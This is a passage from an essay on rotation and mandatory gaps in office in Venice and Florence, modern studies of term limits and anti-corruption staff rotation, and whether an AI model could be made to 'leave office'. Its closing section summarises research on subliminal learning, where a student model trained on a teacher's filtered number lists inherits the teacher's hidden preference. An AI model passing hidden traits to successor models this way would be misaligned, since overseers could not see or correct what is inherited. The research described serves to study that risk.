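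Niccolò Machiavelli, later famous for *The Prince*, became second chancellor in 1498. By 1505 he had written 5,493 letters in his own hand, about two a day, mostly for the Signoria and the Ten, the board that handled war and diplomacy. Up to sixteen other officials did similar work. A new member of the Ten who wanted to know how a campaign was going would naturally have asked one of them.

A chancellor had no right to stay in office. Statutes of 1325 required the Signoria and the two colleges to elect one every year, and a change in the political mood could end a long career. Niccolò Monachi succeeded his father as chancellor in 1348 but lost the post in 1375. Machiavelli lost his in 1512, when the Medici returned. Garfagnini (2015) notes in *Tra politica, clientele e senso dello stato* that Scala survived the Medici's fall in 1494, even though he had been the family's confidant.

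### The Venetian secretaries

The grand chancellor ranked just below the procurators of St Mark and wore purple like the doge. He could enter every council but could not vote, because only nobles could. He supervised about a hundred clerks and kept the treaties with foreign powers in a locked closet that only he could open. Forty-five men held the post between 1268 and the end of the republic in 1797, for an average of almost twelve years each.

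The clerks and secretaries came from a limited group of citizen families who ranked below the nobility. They entered by examination and rose through several grades. In 1456 the Council of Ten called the chancery the heart of the state.

The four secretaries of the Council of Ten did some of the most sensitive work. They served for life until the early seventeenth century, according to Lonardi's study of Venetian state secrecy, *L'anima dei governi*. Their knowledge of public business and the law gave them more influence than many nobles in the Great Council had.

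One of the four worked for the State Inquisitors, the three-man tribunal that investigated leaks of secrets. He kept the tribunal's papers and cash, handled letters in cipher, recorded interrogations and dealt with many of its informers. The Inquisitors were supposed to serve for a year but often had to leave early because they had taken another office. In 1602–03 eleven men served, and only one completed the year.

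In October 1652 the Inquisitors warned that very serious matters could easily be forgotten, especially when they and their secretary changed at the same time. They started a register of important business, and from 1661 the secretary had to read it whenever a new group of Inquisitors took over. An informer had already noticed the problem in 1621. He demanded a formal promise of payment before he would intercept Spanish messages, because Venetian magistrates changed and one would not honour what another had promised.

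Francesco Verdizzotti, who served the Inquisitors for twelve years between 1651 and 1667, left a manual for later secretaries when he retired. It drew on 21 years of work for the Council of Ten.

Venice eventually applied mandatory gaps to the secretaries as well. From the early seventeenth century the secretaries of the Ten had to rotate, partly to curb the power they had gained, and in 1628 the Senate took over their election. But the Inquisitors kept much of their continuity. Angelo Nicolosi served them for four years at a time, left for two and came back, and so held the post for 24 of the 34 years from 1667 to 1701. Like the nobles he served, he spent his gaps in another office. In 1692 the grand chancellor praised him for filling nine volumes during his last two *contumacie*, when he was handling church business for the Senate.

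| Position | Time in post | Main work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signoria, Florence | 2 months | Final decisions on policy | A gap of two or three years |
| First chancellor, Florence | Up to 32 years | Foreign letters, ambassadors' instructions | The government could replace him |
| The Ten, Florence | Usually 6 months | War and diplomacy | Citizens could refuse to elect a new board |
| Grand chancellor, Venice | Life | Treaties, archives, clerks | No vote |
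| Secretary to the State Inquisitors, Venice | Often 4 years, then 2 away | Ciphers, informers, cash | The Senate elected him to the group of four |

(The last row describes the later seventeenth century.)

### Did the secretaries make policy?

Machiavelli's militia is the clearest case of a secretary making policy. Florence hired mercenaries, and he wanted it to use its own subjects instead. He persuaded Piero Soderini, the Standard-bearer of Justice. Soderini doubted that the leading citizens would agree, so he began enrolling men in the countryside without holding an advisory meeting. The recruits drilled on holidays in the Swiss manner and paraded in the main square, several hundred at a time, until the idea was popular enough to become law in 1506. Guidi notes that the Medici revived the system in 1514, two years after they had dismissed Machiavelli.

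Secretaries could also influence decisions through the information they passed on. When a Spanish and papal army threatened Florence in the summer of 1512, the chancellors collected reports from officials in the areas at risk and selected some to read aloud in the councils. Guidi gives no sign that they used this role to influence anyone, but they were well placed to do so.

Venice's decision to rotate the secretaries of the Council of Ten is probably the best evidence that the secretaries had power. The nobles would have had little reason to rotate them if they had only written down what they heard.

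Scala's career suggests less independence. His biographer, Brown (1979), presents him as an abler man than earlier historians had thought, but the most important decisions were not his. The sixteenth-century Florentine statesman Guicciardini wrote that Lorenzo de' Medici's advice decided all the affairs of the republic (*History of Italy and History of Florence*, 1964 translation). Scala went on working for the new government of 1494 when it undid much of the Medici system.

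Venetian secretaries usually wrote in the name of a council, so it is hard to know what any one of them thought. *‘Prostrate before your most merciful feet’* (2016) identifies their petitions as a rare exception. In these, secretaries described their long service to the Council of Ten and often asked for a raise, a promotion or a favour for their children. Their humble tone is weak evidence that they did not control their employers, because even an influential secretary would have written humbly when asking for more money.

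Knapton and colleagues mention a few fifteenth-century secretaries who used their training in classical literature to defend Venice's territorial expansion. That made them useful to the nobles, but the nobles had chosen the policy. The nobles could also be ruthless with secretaries. Nicolò Aurelio became grand chancellor in August 1523, supposedly for life, but the Council of Ten dismissed and exiled him within a year.

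The secretaries seem to have had real influence but little power to act without a patron. Machiavelli, for example, needed Soderini's backing for his militia. No chancellor could control who got into office the way the Medici did.

### Keeping experience among the officeholders

Venetian nobles depended less on their secretaries than Florentine priors did, because so many of the nobles had done similar work before. In the 1670s, 43 men served as State Inquisitors, and Lonardi finds that only 18 held the post just once in their careers. Andrea Erizzo held it twelve times between 1671 and 1709.

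Moves between related posts also gave nobles wider experience. In *Servants of the Republic*, Jones (2010) traced the careers of nearly three dozen legally trained nobles between 1400 and 1509. They served most often as ambassadors, but they also governed mainland cities and held many of the highest offices at home. A man who had negotiated with a foreign court could later advise on policy towards it.

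Some nobles thought small councils needed this experience most. In 1677 Battista Nani told the Great Council that a senator's vote had 263 others to balance it, while a vote in the Council of Ten had only sixteen. He was arguing for keeping less established nobles out of the Ten, which suited families like his own, but he was right that one ignorant member can do more damage in a group of seventeen than in a group of 264.

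Raines found that nobles preparing for their next post sent scribes to copy the state documents they would need and kept the copies in their studies at home. This must have favoured families who had held office before, since a son could read what his father had collected.

Venice also required ambassadors to report to the Senate when they came home, and from 1425 it wanted these reports in writing. A report typically described a foreign ruler's character, advisers, income and armed forces, so the next ambassador didn't have to start from nothing. But sharing knowledge with the whole Senate led to leaks. In 1646 the ambassador in Paris complained that everyone at the French court knew what was in his dispatches. As proof he enclosed a letter he had obtained there, which summarised one dispatch and the Senate's debate about it.

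Florence relied more on its advisory meetings, where experienced men could tell the priors what earlier governments had tried. But a leader could ignore these meetings. Guicciardini writes that Lorenzo's son Piero allied with Naples without telling the principal citizens, whom the government had always consulted on serious matters. The alliance alarmed Milan's ruler, Lodovico Sforza, who then looked for support elsewhere, and in 1494 a French army marched into Italy.

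Florence's other remedy was a board with a longer term, the Ten. From 1384 the city gave this board special powers in wartime. Its members usually served six months, three times as long as a prior. The Ten had their own secretary, archive and envoys. By the end of the fifteenth century the board had become permanent in practice, though it was still temporary in principle.

### The war for Pisa and the lifetime Standard-bearer

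Florence fought part of its long war to recover Pisa, which had broken away in 1494, without this board. Taxes were high, the war was going badly, and many citizens blamed the Ten. In 1499 the citizens let the board's term run out without electing a new board, and the Signoria took over its work. That summer the army broke through Pisa's walls but failed to take the city.

Machiavelli argues in his *Discourses* (I.39) that the decision was disastrous because it removed the men who had been managing the war sensibly but did not end the war, and that Florence also lost Arezzo and other places in the resulting disorder. He had been the Ten's secretary, which gave him inside knowledge but also a reason to defend them, and he makes too much of one cause. Disease had weakened the army at Pisa, and one of Cesare Borgia's captains helped Arezzo rebel in 1502. Still, Florence brought back the Ten,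 so its citizens had evidently come to regret leaving a war to priors who changed every two months.

In 1502 the Florentines went further and made the Standard-bearer's office lifelong, partly on the model of the Venetian doge. The Great Council elected Soderini. The eight priors who sat with him continued to rotate, and a tax dispute in 1506, during the war, shows how much that rotation could matter.

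Soderini wanted heavy taxes to pay the interest on the public debt, and he put the proposal to a vote in the Great Council 106 times without success. At one point he excluded members who had recently fallen behind on their taxes, many of them young men who opposed him. This so annoyed some of his supporters that they voted against him as well.

Then a new Signoria took office. Soderini wanted to continue, but one of the new priors, Giovan Battista Ridolfi, said it wasn't right to fight the people. The government settled the debt arrangements for eight months and imposed no new tax. As soon as that Signoria left, the government proposed taxes less than half as heavy as the first ones, along with higher customs duties, and these passed easily.

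So policy changed when the priors changed, although the Standard-bearer and the council stayed the same. It is less clear that the change did any harm. Soderini had already had 106 chances to persuade the council, and he stopped only when a newcomer made him. The later taxes may also have passed only because they were lighter.

A permanent Standard-bearer gave Florence more continuity. Pisa finally surrendered in 1509, and Soderini's long partnership with Machiavelli produced the militia. But Soderini also had more freedom to ignore experienced advisers. In 1505 he ordered an assault on Pisa that they opposed, and used popular enthusiasm for it to pressure them. The artillery brought down part of the wall, but the infantry refused to fight properly and the army had to withdraw.

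Soderini also hired Don Michelotto, a notoriously cruel Spaniard who had worked for Cesare Borgia, to police the countryside and lead the militia. Before the appointment, Soderini had Machiavelli privately ask several leading citizens for their views. When they objected, Soderini avoided an advisory meeting and got the appointment approved by the Eighty, a smaller council, after more than one vote. Some citizens feared that Soderini meant to use Don Michelotto to make himself a tyrant.

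In 1512, opponents of Piero Soderini, Florence's Standard-bearer for life, forced him out of office. Machiavelli later wrote that a Standard-bearer for life could easily make himself prince if he was clever and wicked, and could easily be driven out if he was good and weak.

### Four writers on rotation and experience

Machiavelli thought it dangerous to keep an experienced man in command of an army, though he understood why a state would want to. In the *Discourses* (III.24) he argues that extending military commands helped to destroy the Roman republic. In 327 BC the Senate let Publilius Philo keep his command after his year as consul because he was close to taking a city. The decision was sensible, but it set a precedent. As extensions became common, fewer men learned to command, and soldiers who spent years under one general became loyal to him rather than to the Senate. This, he says,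 is how Marius, Sulla and finally Caesar found armies that would follow them against the state.

Guicciardini replied, in his notes on the *Discourses*, that the long commands had given these men their opportunity but that the city's corruption was the underlying cause. Venice offers some support for his view. The mercenary Bartolomeo Colleoni commanded its land army for about twenty years, until he died in 1475, and never turned on the city. But he was a hired outsider, and Venice sent nobles to watch its commanders.

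Machiavelli's argument also has little force against long service in a chancery, since a chancellor commands no troops. Machiavelli himself stayed in the Florentine chancery for fourteen years. In *The Art of War* he recommended moving militia commanders to a different place every year.

Guicciardini worried more about inexperience. In the *Discorso di Logrogno* (1512), he argued that a republic whose magistrates keep changing needs someone permanently in charge of its affairs. He supported a Standard-bearer for life, kept in check by a senate of experienced men who would also serve for life. A permanent leader can go on making the same mistakes, as Soderini's critics thought he did. Guicciardini's senate was meant to prevent that, but Florence never tried it in this form. Venice got much of the same benefit by repeatedly bringing experienced men back, without giving any of them a senate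 seat for life.

James Harrington, an English writer who admired Venice, designed a more regular system in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656). His senate would have 300 members with three-year terms. A hundred would leave each year, so the other 200 would always have at least a year's experience. Those who left would have to stay out for as long as they had served. Harrington thought letting men stay in office longer would stop the natural movement of a republic.

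Making the gap between terms as long as the term itself does not guarantee that power spreads widely, because it requires only twice as many men as seats. The same 600 men could have filled Harrington's senate indefinitely, much as a small group kept returning as savi grandi in Venice. Harrington also wanted to limit how much land anyone could own, so that a few rich families could not dominate the elections.

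Alexander Hamilton made a much fuller case against compulsory gaps in *Federalist* No. 72 (1788). He was defending the proposed US constitution, which let presidents stand for re-election without limit. He thought a temporary exclusion would do nearly as much harm as a permanent one.

He argued that a president who had to leave however well he performed would have less reason to perform well. This problem seems less serious when the wait is short. A savio grande who hoped to return after six months had to keep the good opinion of the people who would vote on him. In Florence, selection by lot had already weakened the incentive, because a prior could not earn another term just by doing a good job.

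Hamilton also thought that a greedy man would take what he could before he left office, and that an ambitious one might try to stay by force. He imagined former presidents "wandering among the people like discontented ghosts". Venice and Florence avoided some of this because a man who left one office could expect to move to another council or board soon. That made leaving less of a loss, though it did not stop corruption.

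Hamilton warned that a mandatory gap could exclude the person a country needed in an emergency. Florence dealt with emergencies through special commissions and the Ten, and Venice could send an experienced man to any post that his contumacia did not cover. Both solutions depended on having several powerful offices. In a country with one president, a departing president has no equivalent office to move to, so Hamilton's objection applies more strongly to the presidency, the office he was discussing.

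He expected a change of leaders to bring a change of policy, and Florence's tax dispute of 1506 fits that expectation. Venice reduced the problem by replacing only three of the six savi grandi at a time.

Hamilton's remaining objection was that a compulsory gap wastes experience as soon as someone has gained it. That was largely true of Florence's Signoria, whose members left after two months, and the city spent more than a century building boards and a chancery to make up for the lost experience. Venice lost much less, because a man who had to leave the College could usually take what he knew to another council.

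## What do modern studies of forced turnover in office find?

It is hard to say how much the mandatory gaps achieved in Venice and Florence, because we cannot see how either city would have fared without them. Modern researchers have better comparisons, because some governments have barred certain politicians from standing again while letting similar ones stay, and in laboratory experiments the researchers decide who deals with whom.

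No study tests a rule quite like the contumacia or the divieto. The nearest equivalents are term limits, which make a politician leave after a set number of terms, and staff rotation, which regularly moves officials between posts.

### Rotation and bribery

In June 1998 the German government directed its departments to rotate staff in posts at particular risk of corruption. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the idea with a game for pairs of players, a "firm" and an "official". The instructions never mentioned bribery.

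In each of 30 rounds, the firm could offer the official up to nine talers, the game's currency, for a fee of two talers. If the official accepted, the experimenter tripled the amount. The official then chose between two outcomes. One paid each player 36 talers. The other paid the firm 56 and the official 30, and cost each of the 16 other people in the session three talers. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3 per cent risk that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing.

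A selfish official would take the money and then choose the first outcome, which paid her six talers more. The bribe worked only if she returned the favour, which a firm that would meet her again could reward in the next round. Some firms and officials stayed together for all 30 rounds, while others changed partners at random after every round.

With fixed partners, firms offered an average of 2.93 talers per round, and officials chose the harmful outcome 43.3 per cent of the time. With changing partners, the figures fell to 1.65 talers and 14.3 per cent.

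The experiment was small, with 54 people in the rotation sessions and 36 in the fixed-partner sessions, which came from an earlier experiment. Most of the players were students. Abbink also left out the drawbacks of rotation, such as the need for training and the loss of experience.

Another limitation, which matters more for a place like Venice, is that the firms could not know they were meeting the same officials again. Each firm met only three officials, so it faced the same one about every third round. Venetian nobles who took turns in office knew who was coming back.

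Later experiments mostly support the result for officials. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning the favour when bribed. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer and made fewer harmful decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries were less likely to return a favour when their partners kept changing. German firms also offered fewer and smaller bribes.

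Rotation is harder to test in real offices because governments often introduce it after a scandal, when officials are already being more careful. A drop in bribery after a transfer policy could also come from better monitoring or new managers. Customs services are an obvious place to study rotation, because many move officers between offices at regular intervals. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* cites estimates that some developing countries lose 30 per cent or more of their customs revenue to corruption.

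Some of the best field evidence on long relationships comes from politicians. Coviello and Gagliarducci (2017), in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, examined public works contracts that Italian towns awarded between 2000 and 2005. They compared towns where the mayor narrowly won another term with towns where the mayor narrowly lost. Chance largely decides elections that close, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be similar.

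An additional term for the mayor reduced the number of bidders by about 11 per cent and raised the chance that the same firm would win repeatedly by about 26 per cent. The effect on cost was much smaller, about €3,400 on an average contract of €540,000.

The study also compared mayors elected just before and just after March 1993, when Italy introduced a limit of two terms. Terms that had started before the reform did not count, so the mayors elected just before it could serve one term more. The results were similar. Coviello and Gagliarducci think that mayors and local firms gradually learned to collude. They did not observe collusion directly, but they found that works also took longer to finish under mayors who had served longer, which makes it less likely that these mayors were paying more for better service.

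### Relatives who take the seat

The Philippines provides the closest modern test of a bar that covers a politician but not his family. Its 1987 constitution limited congressmen and provincial governors to three consecutive three-year terms. They could return after sitting out one term, and they could run for a different office immediately. The constitution also prohibited political dynasties "as may be defined by law", but 23 years later Congress, which dynasties controlled, had still not defined them.

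In *Political Reform and Elite Persistence*, Querubin (2013) collected the results of 3,104 Philippine races for Congress and governor from 1946 to 2007 and identified relatives by their surnames. This method works better in the Philippines than it would have in Florence, because in 1849 the colony's governor drew up a catalogue of 61,000 surnames and had different ones assigned to different towns. Two politicians from one province who share a surname are therefore probably related.

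Querubin compared politicians in their third consecutive term with those in their second, both before 1972, when the country had no term limits, and after 1987. The limits removed individuals from office. But when he counted a family as still in power if a relative took over the seat, the estimated effect fell by almost half. When he also counted moves to other major offices, the effect was no longer statistically significant. For governors' families, it was close to zero.

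The first congressmen to reach the limit, 83 in all, had to leave in 1998, and relatives won 36 of their seats. Some relatives served only until the original congressman could return. Antonio Cuenco of Cebu City gave way to his wife, Nancy, in 1998, took the seat back in 2001 and held it for another nine years.

Other families used the term limit to gain a second office. Pedro Romualdo, the congressman for Camiguin, ran for governor in 1998, and his son Jurdin took his seat in Congress. When both men reached their term limits in 2007, they swapped offices. The Soranzo brothers had taken turns in office in a similar way in Venice.

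The limits may also have protected politicians before their final term. The share of first-term congressmen who won a second term rose from 45 per cent before 1972 to 63 per cent after 1987. Querubin suggests that strong challengers preferred to wait for the incumbent to leave. No race for Congress was uncontested in the earlier period, but 63 races were after 1987, nearly all of them with an incumbent running. Politicians also gained more media coverage and more public money to distribute in these years, so the limits may not explain the whole change.

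The limits may have affected families despite the main result. In another version of the analysis, Querubin made the time in office before and after 1987 more comparable and still found a significant effect on congressmen's families. But he had no data on city mayors or vice-governors, posts that many politicians moved to, so he probably undercounted the families that stayed in power.

A later study found the same pattern among Philippine mayors. Labonne, Parsa and Querubin, in *Political Dynasties, Term Limits, and Female Political Empowerment*, found that term limits led many more women to run for mayor and win, but that female relatives of the departing mayors accounted for the entire increase. A Cato Institute summary of the research suggests that a man forced out by the limit may be too young to have a son who can stand for office, so he has to rely on his wife.

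The results from Italy are more encouraging. In 2014 and 2022 Italy let mayors of smaller towns serve three terms instead of two. In *Gender Equality Through Turnover*, Kansikas and Bagues (2026) found that this left fewer openings for politicians early in their careers, and estimated that the share of women mayors would have been 8 percentage points higher without the change. So a stricter limit can bring in new people, at least where fewer seats pass from husband to wife.

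But an Italian mayor can still try to choose his successor. Boetti, Franzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Separating the Accountability and Competence Effects of Mayors on Municipal Spending*, note that a mayor who has reached the term limit can put forward one of his deputies as a candidate. A rule about relatives would not prevent this, just as the divieto did not stop the Medici from relying on allies.

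### The last term before a bar

Rotation can break up a corrupt relationship, but it may also remove a reason to behave well. A mayor who cannot run again no longer has to worry that voters will punish him at the next election.

Ferraz and Finan (2009), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, studied forced turnover in Brazil, where mayors can serve only two consecutive terms. From 2003 the federal government chose which municipalities to audit by public lottery, so mayors could not influence whether auditors came. Ferraz and Finan read the reports from the first 11 lotteries and estimated how much federal money had gone missing through fraud, inflated prices and rigged contracts.

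In municipalities with second-term mayors, auditors linked about 7.4 per cent of the money they examined to corruption. The share was two percentage points, or 27 per cent, lower under first-term mayors. The two groups differed little in places with local media or a public prosecutor.

The lottery chose which mayors to audit, but not which could run again. Second-term mayors had more experience and had already won re-election, and either might explain some of the difference. Ferraz and Finan therefore also looked at close elections, and compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won again. They concluded that political skill and experience did not explain the result.

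More recent work has weakened that conclusion. Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, used the language model GPT-4 to analyse 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015, about 185,000 pages. First-term mayors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to have any corruption in their reports, but the study found no significant difference in the number of cases or in the share of money involved, the original study's main measure. A comparison of close elections also found no significant difference.

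The effect also varied over time. First-term mayors were less corrupt in 2003–04, as Ferraz and Finan had found, and again in 2013–15. Between 2005 and 2012 there was almost no difference.

Dahis and colleagues think prosecutions may be part of the reason. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution within five years than those elected in 2000, and the risk fell again for those elected in 2012. If both groups of mayors feared the courts, the next election would have mattered less. The explanation fits the earlier finding about local prosecutors, but it rests on only four mayoral terms, and other things changed in Brazil during those years.

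Chile provides a cleaner test because a reform there introduced term limits during a term. The limits counted past service, so a third of mayors unexpectedly learned that they could not run again. *Does electoral accountability matter?* (García Cornejo and Hélie, 2026) could therefore follow the same mayors before and after they lost the chance of re-election.

The share of spending that these mayors awarded through discretionary procurement rose by 9 to 17 per cent. The rise was concentrated in areas such as consultancy and items for private use, with no matching rise in health or education. The increase disappeared after the mayors left, but their successors did no better than the municipalities had done before the reform.

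Discretionary spending is not always corrupt. These mayors may also have been reacting partly to a limit they had not expected, while a politician who knows about a limit from the start can plan for it. Still, the evidence here that losing the chance of re-election can change how a politician behaves is stronger than the evidence from the Brazilian comparison.

A mayor's staff may react in the opposite way. *Effectiveness of Term Limits Combating Administrative Corruption* (Rodriguez, 2025) compares Portuguese municipalities at the 2013 elections, when some mayors had to leave and others could stand again. Career public servants committed far fewer corruption offences where the mayor had to leave. Rodriguez suggests that they had less reason to join a corrupt scheme that would soon end. The study measures offences by staff, so the mayors themselves could have behaved worse.

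### When experienced people leave

Term limits in US state legislatures show who can gain power when experienced politicians have to leave office. Twenty-one states adopted limits in the early 1990s. Carey, Niemi and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 for *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2006). By then, the limits had begun to remove legislators in 11 states.

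Carey and colleagues report that term limits on legislators had almost no effect on the kinds of people who won seats. But the limits weakened party leaders and committee chairs, and gave governors and the bureaucracy more influence over legislation. Legislators facing a limit also paid less attention to their districts and more to other concerns.

These results depend on what legislators told the researchers, and the states that adopted limits may already have differed from the others. But *On the Outside Looking In*, a survey of lobbyists in five states with term limits, also found strong agreement that influence had moved from the legislature towards the governor and administrative agencies. In an earlier book, Carey, Niemi and Powell said only that the legislature's own staff might have gained power.

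These studies offer some support for the worry about expertise capture, though a governor's power also comes from the office itself. A later review, *Effects of Term Limits* (2011), concluded that the limits had neither fixed legislatures as supporters promised nor ruined them as opponents predicted.

In Brazil, by contrast, new municipal governments also replaced many of the permanent staff, including headmasters and teachers. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, compared municipalities where the mayor's party narrowly lost with those where it narrowly won. Test scores in municipal schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower where it lost.

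This is a fairly small effect, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. The most convincing detail is that local schools not run by the municipality showed no such change. If a local recession, for example, had both brought down the mayor's party and harmed children's schoolwork, scores in those schools should have fallen too.

Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the Brazilian result but found no effect on schools when he applied the same method to changes of party in Chile. Perhaps new mayors there replace fewer school staff, or replace them less disruptively.

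The Brazilian study measures the effects of a change of party, so it doesn't directly test term limits. A mayor who has to leave may hand over to a party colleague who keeps the same staff.

### What the studies suggest about the old rules

The length of the gap is the hardest feature to judge from this research, because most of the studies compare politicians who can stand again with politicians who cannot. They do not compare short gaps with long ones. But it is possible to calculate how much of the time each rule lets one person spend in office:

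| Office | Longest unbroken service | Gap | Maximum share of time in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippine congressman | 9 years | 3 years | 75% |
| Savio grande, Venice | 6 months | 6 months | 50% |
| Council of Ten, with the longer gap | 1 year | 2 years | 33% |
| Prior in Florence, with a three-year gap | 2 months | 3 years | 5% |

A Philippine congressman and a Florentine prior could both face a gap of three years, but a Philippine family could bridge it far more easily. The Cuencos needed one relative to hold the seat for one term. A Florentine family would have had to keep the seat through 18 consecutive two-month terms, even though names were drawn by lot and close relatives barred one another from office.

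The Philippine limit also gave challengers a reason to wait, because they knew the incumbent would leave after nine years at most. Challengers could hardly wait out an incumbent in this way among the savi grandi or in the Signoria, where nobody could serve two terms in a row.

The Philippine evidence also helps explain why it mattered which relatives a rule covered. The Inquirer opinion column *Political Dynasties and the Realities of Power* describes several current reform proposals. One would bar close relatives from standing, another would cover wider family networks, and a third would only stop relatives from holding office in the same area at the same time.

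The third proposal resembles the usual Venetian rule. It would have prevented the Romualdos from being governor and congressman at the same time, but Nancy Cuenco could still have replaced her husband once he had left office. To stop her, a rule would also have to cover relatives of people who had recently held the seat, as the Florentine divieto may have done, and to include wives and in-laws, whom the divieto did not cover.

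The prospect of returning to office gave a savio grande the incentive that the Chilean mayors had just lost. But anyone who had a corrupt arrangement with him could also expect him back, so they had less reason to end it. In the laboratory experiments, players could not recognise a former partner, so they could not resume an old arrangement. The contumacia was probably much less effective against bribery than those experiments suggest, especially when a noble moved straight to another powerful office.

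A longer gap would make a corrupt arrangement harder to resume, but it would also weaken the reward for good conduct. A greater risk of prosecution might make up for the weaker reward, since Brazilian mayors who could not run again seem to have behaved about as well as the others when prosecution was more likely. Venice would have found it hard to create that risk, judging by the Censors' reluctance to prosecute other nobles.

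The research on permanent staff supports both cities' decision to keep their secretaries when officeholders changed. If every new Signoria had replaced the chancery, as new Brazilian mayors replaced headmasters, Florence would have faced that disruption six times a year. The American evidence suggests that keeping the staff also had a drawback, because experienced officials may gain influence over newcomers. Venice rotated the secretaries of the Council of Ten because of much the same problem.

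Most of these findings come from elections, so they apply more easily to Venice than to Florence. Even for Venice the comparison is loose, because the nobles who voted in the Great Council often knew the candidates personally and hoped to hold office themselves, while most voters in a Brazilian town depend on the press or an audit to learn what the mayor has done.

The results about re-election apply least well to the Signoria, because good conduct could help a prior only in a later scrutiny, which might be years away. A departing prior also could not choose his wife or deputy as his successor.

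The evidence on bribery and lost experience applies better, because neither problem depends on how an official got the post. Drawing lots may even have reduced bribery, since nobody could be sure which citizens to win over before the draw. But it made the loss of experience worse, because men who had done the job before had no better chance of being drawn.

The comparison with elections works better under the Medici, because a prior who wanted to serve again after his gap had good reason to please the accoppiatori, much as a mayor has reason to please voters.

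## Can an AI system be made to leave office?

It is harder to tell when an AI system has left office than when a Florentine prior had, because several things could count as the AI officeholder. A clerk might confuse two men with the same name, but everyone could see a prior leave the palace when his term ended.

Suppose a ministry uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to decide claims for disability benefit. After a year or two, the ministry wants to impose a gap on the model, as Venice did on its nobles. It would have to say what must leave office and what may replace it. The researchers and companies cited below were writing about AI models for other reasons, so the comparison with Venice and Florence, and what the old rules would mean for a ministry's model, are inferences.

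### What exactly would leave?

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer adjusts during training. A company runs the model by loading the weights onto its computers, and often runs thousands of copies at once. The weights normally stay fixed while the model works, so the system keeps any information it needs about a case in a separate memory, such as a file of notes.

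Models can also be related, because a developer can train an existing base model further or train a new model on text that an older one produced. Models connected in either way belong to the same model lineage.

| What the ministry replaces | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The running copy | Almost nothing, apart from unfinished work | The way it decides claims, and its notes |
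| The stored memory | What the system has on file about claimants and past cases | The way it decides a new claim |
| The weights | The way it decides claims, and the weak points outsiders have found | Traits that the new model shares with its relatives |
| The model lineage | Traits that come from a common base or from a relative's output | Mistakes that most models make, and the ministry's instructions |

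Replacing the running copy would be pointless because it already happens all the time. Two messages from the same person may go to different copies.

Clearing the memory does more, because it removes whatever the system has stored about particular people. But it may not break up a corrupt arrangement, because the person on the other side still remembers it. An adviser who has discovered that a certain phrase gets claims approved will still know the phrase, which will work as well as before because the weights haven't changed.

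For an AI system to leave office, then, at least its weights would have to be replaced. Even then, a gap would work differently from a Venetian one. While a savio grande waited out his six months, his information went out of date and his rivals made friends. Stored weights don't change, so a model could return after two years exactly as it left, only less up to date. Any benefit would have to come from the gap's effects on other people. Staff would learn to use another model, and the ministry would find out whether it could manage without the old one. It might also notice a sudden rise or fall in approvals, which would be a good reason to review the old decisions.

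The same weights can also hold many offices at once, which no noble could do. If the rule covered only the post the model had just left, as the contumacia originally did, the model could stop deciding benefit claims but keep deciding tax appeals. It could also stay in the benefits office as an adviser, much as leading Venetians stayed close to the Council of Ten through the Zonta.

### Can a successor inherit the old model's traits?

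The easiest replacement for a model is usually the same company's next one. *Model deprecations*, a customer page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists a recommended replacement for each model the company withdraws and links to guides for moving to newer Claude models. This is like giving a Florentine prior's seat to his brother, which the divieto prevented.

Whether a rule against relatives would make sense for AI depends on how much related models have in common. Some surprising evidence comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and train a "student", built from the same base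 model, on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about owls, but when asked for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

Researchers have disputed how robust this is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA, a low-compute training method that freezes the original weights and adds a small number of adjustable ones. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also tended to disappear when they tested the student with opening instructions that differed from those in its training.

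Feng and colleagues reran the comparison, adjusting the learning rate separately for each setting. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. They trained students on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher that loved cats. A student with the smallest LoRA addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its weights retrained. But full retraining also passed on the preference when they used far more data. So the effect depends heavily on how a developer trains the student, but it isn't limited to one method.

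For a rule about relatives, it matters more whether the student needs the same base as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues thought the student did, at least for lists of numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with thousands of training runs on small models. They compared each student with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers, and looked for students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did.

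| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

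(The rise is in the probability, in percentage points, that the student names the animal. Chance would rarely push the middle column above about 4 per cent.)

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared base, but it is usually much weaker. In one exception, a run with different starting weights and order, the preference rose by 61 points.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between unrelated models. Qwen students trained on numbers from an OLMo model with a preference for cats named the cat 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent before training. For OLMo students trained on numbers from Qwen, the rate was 1.7 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent before. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Tang and colleagues, who tried a great many settings and were looking for effects too small for a single test to show.

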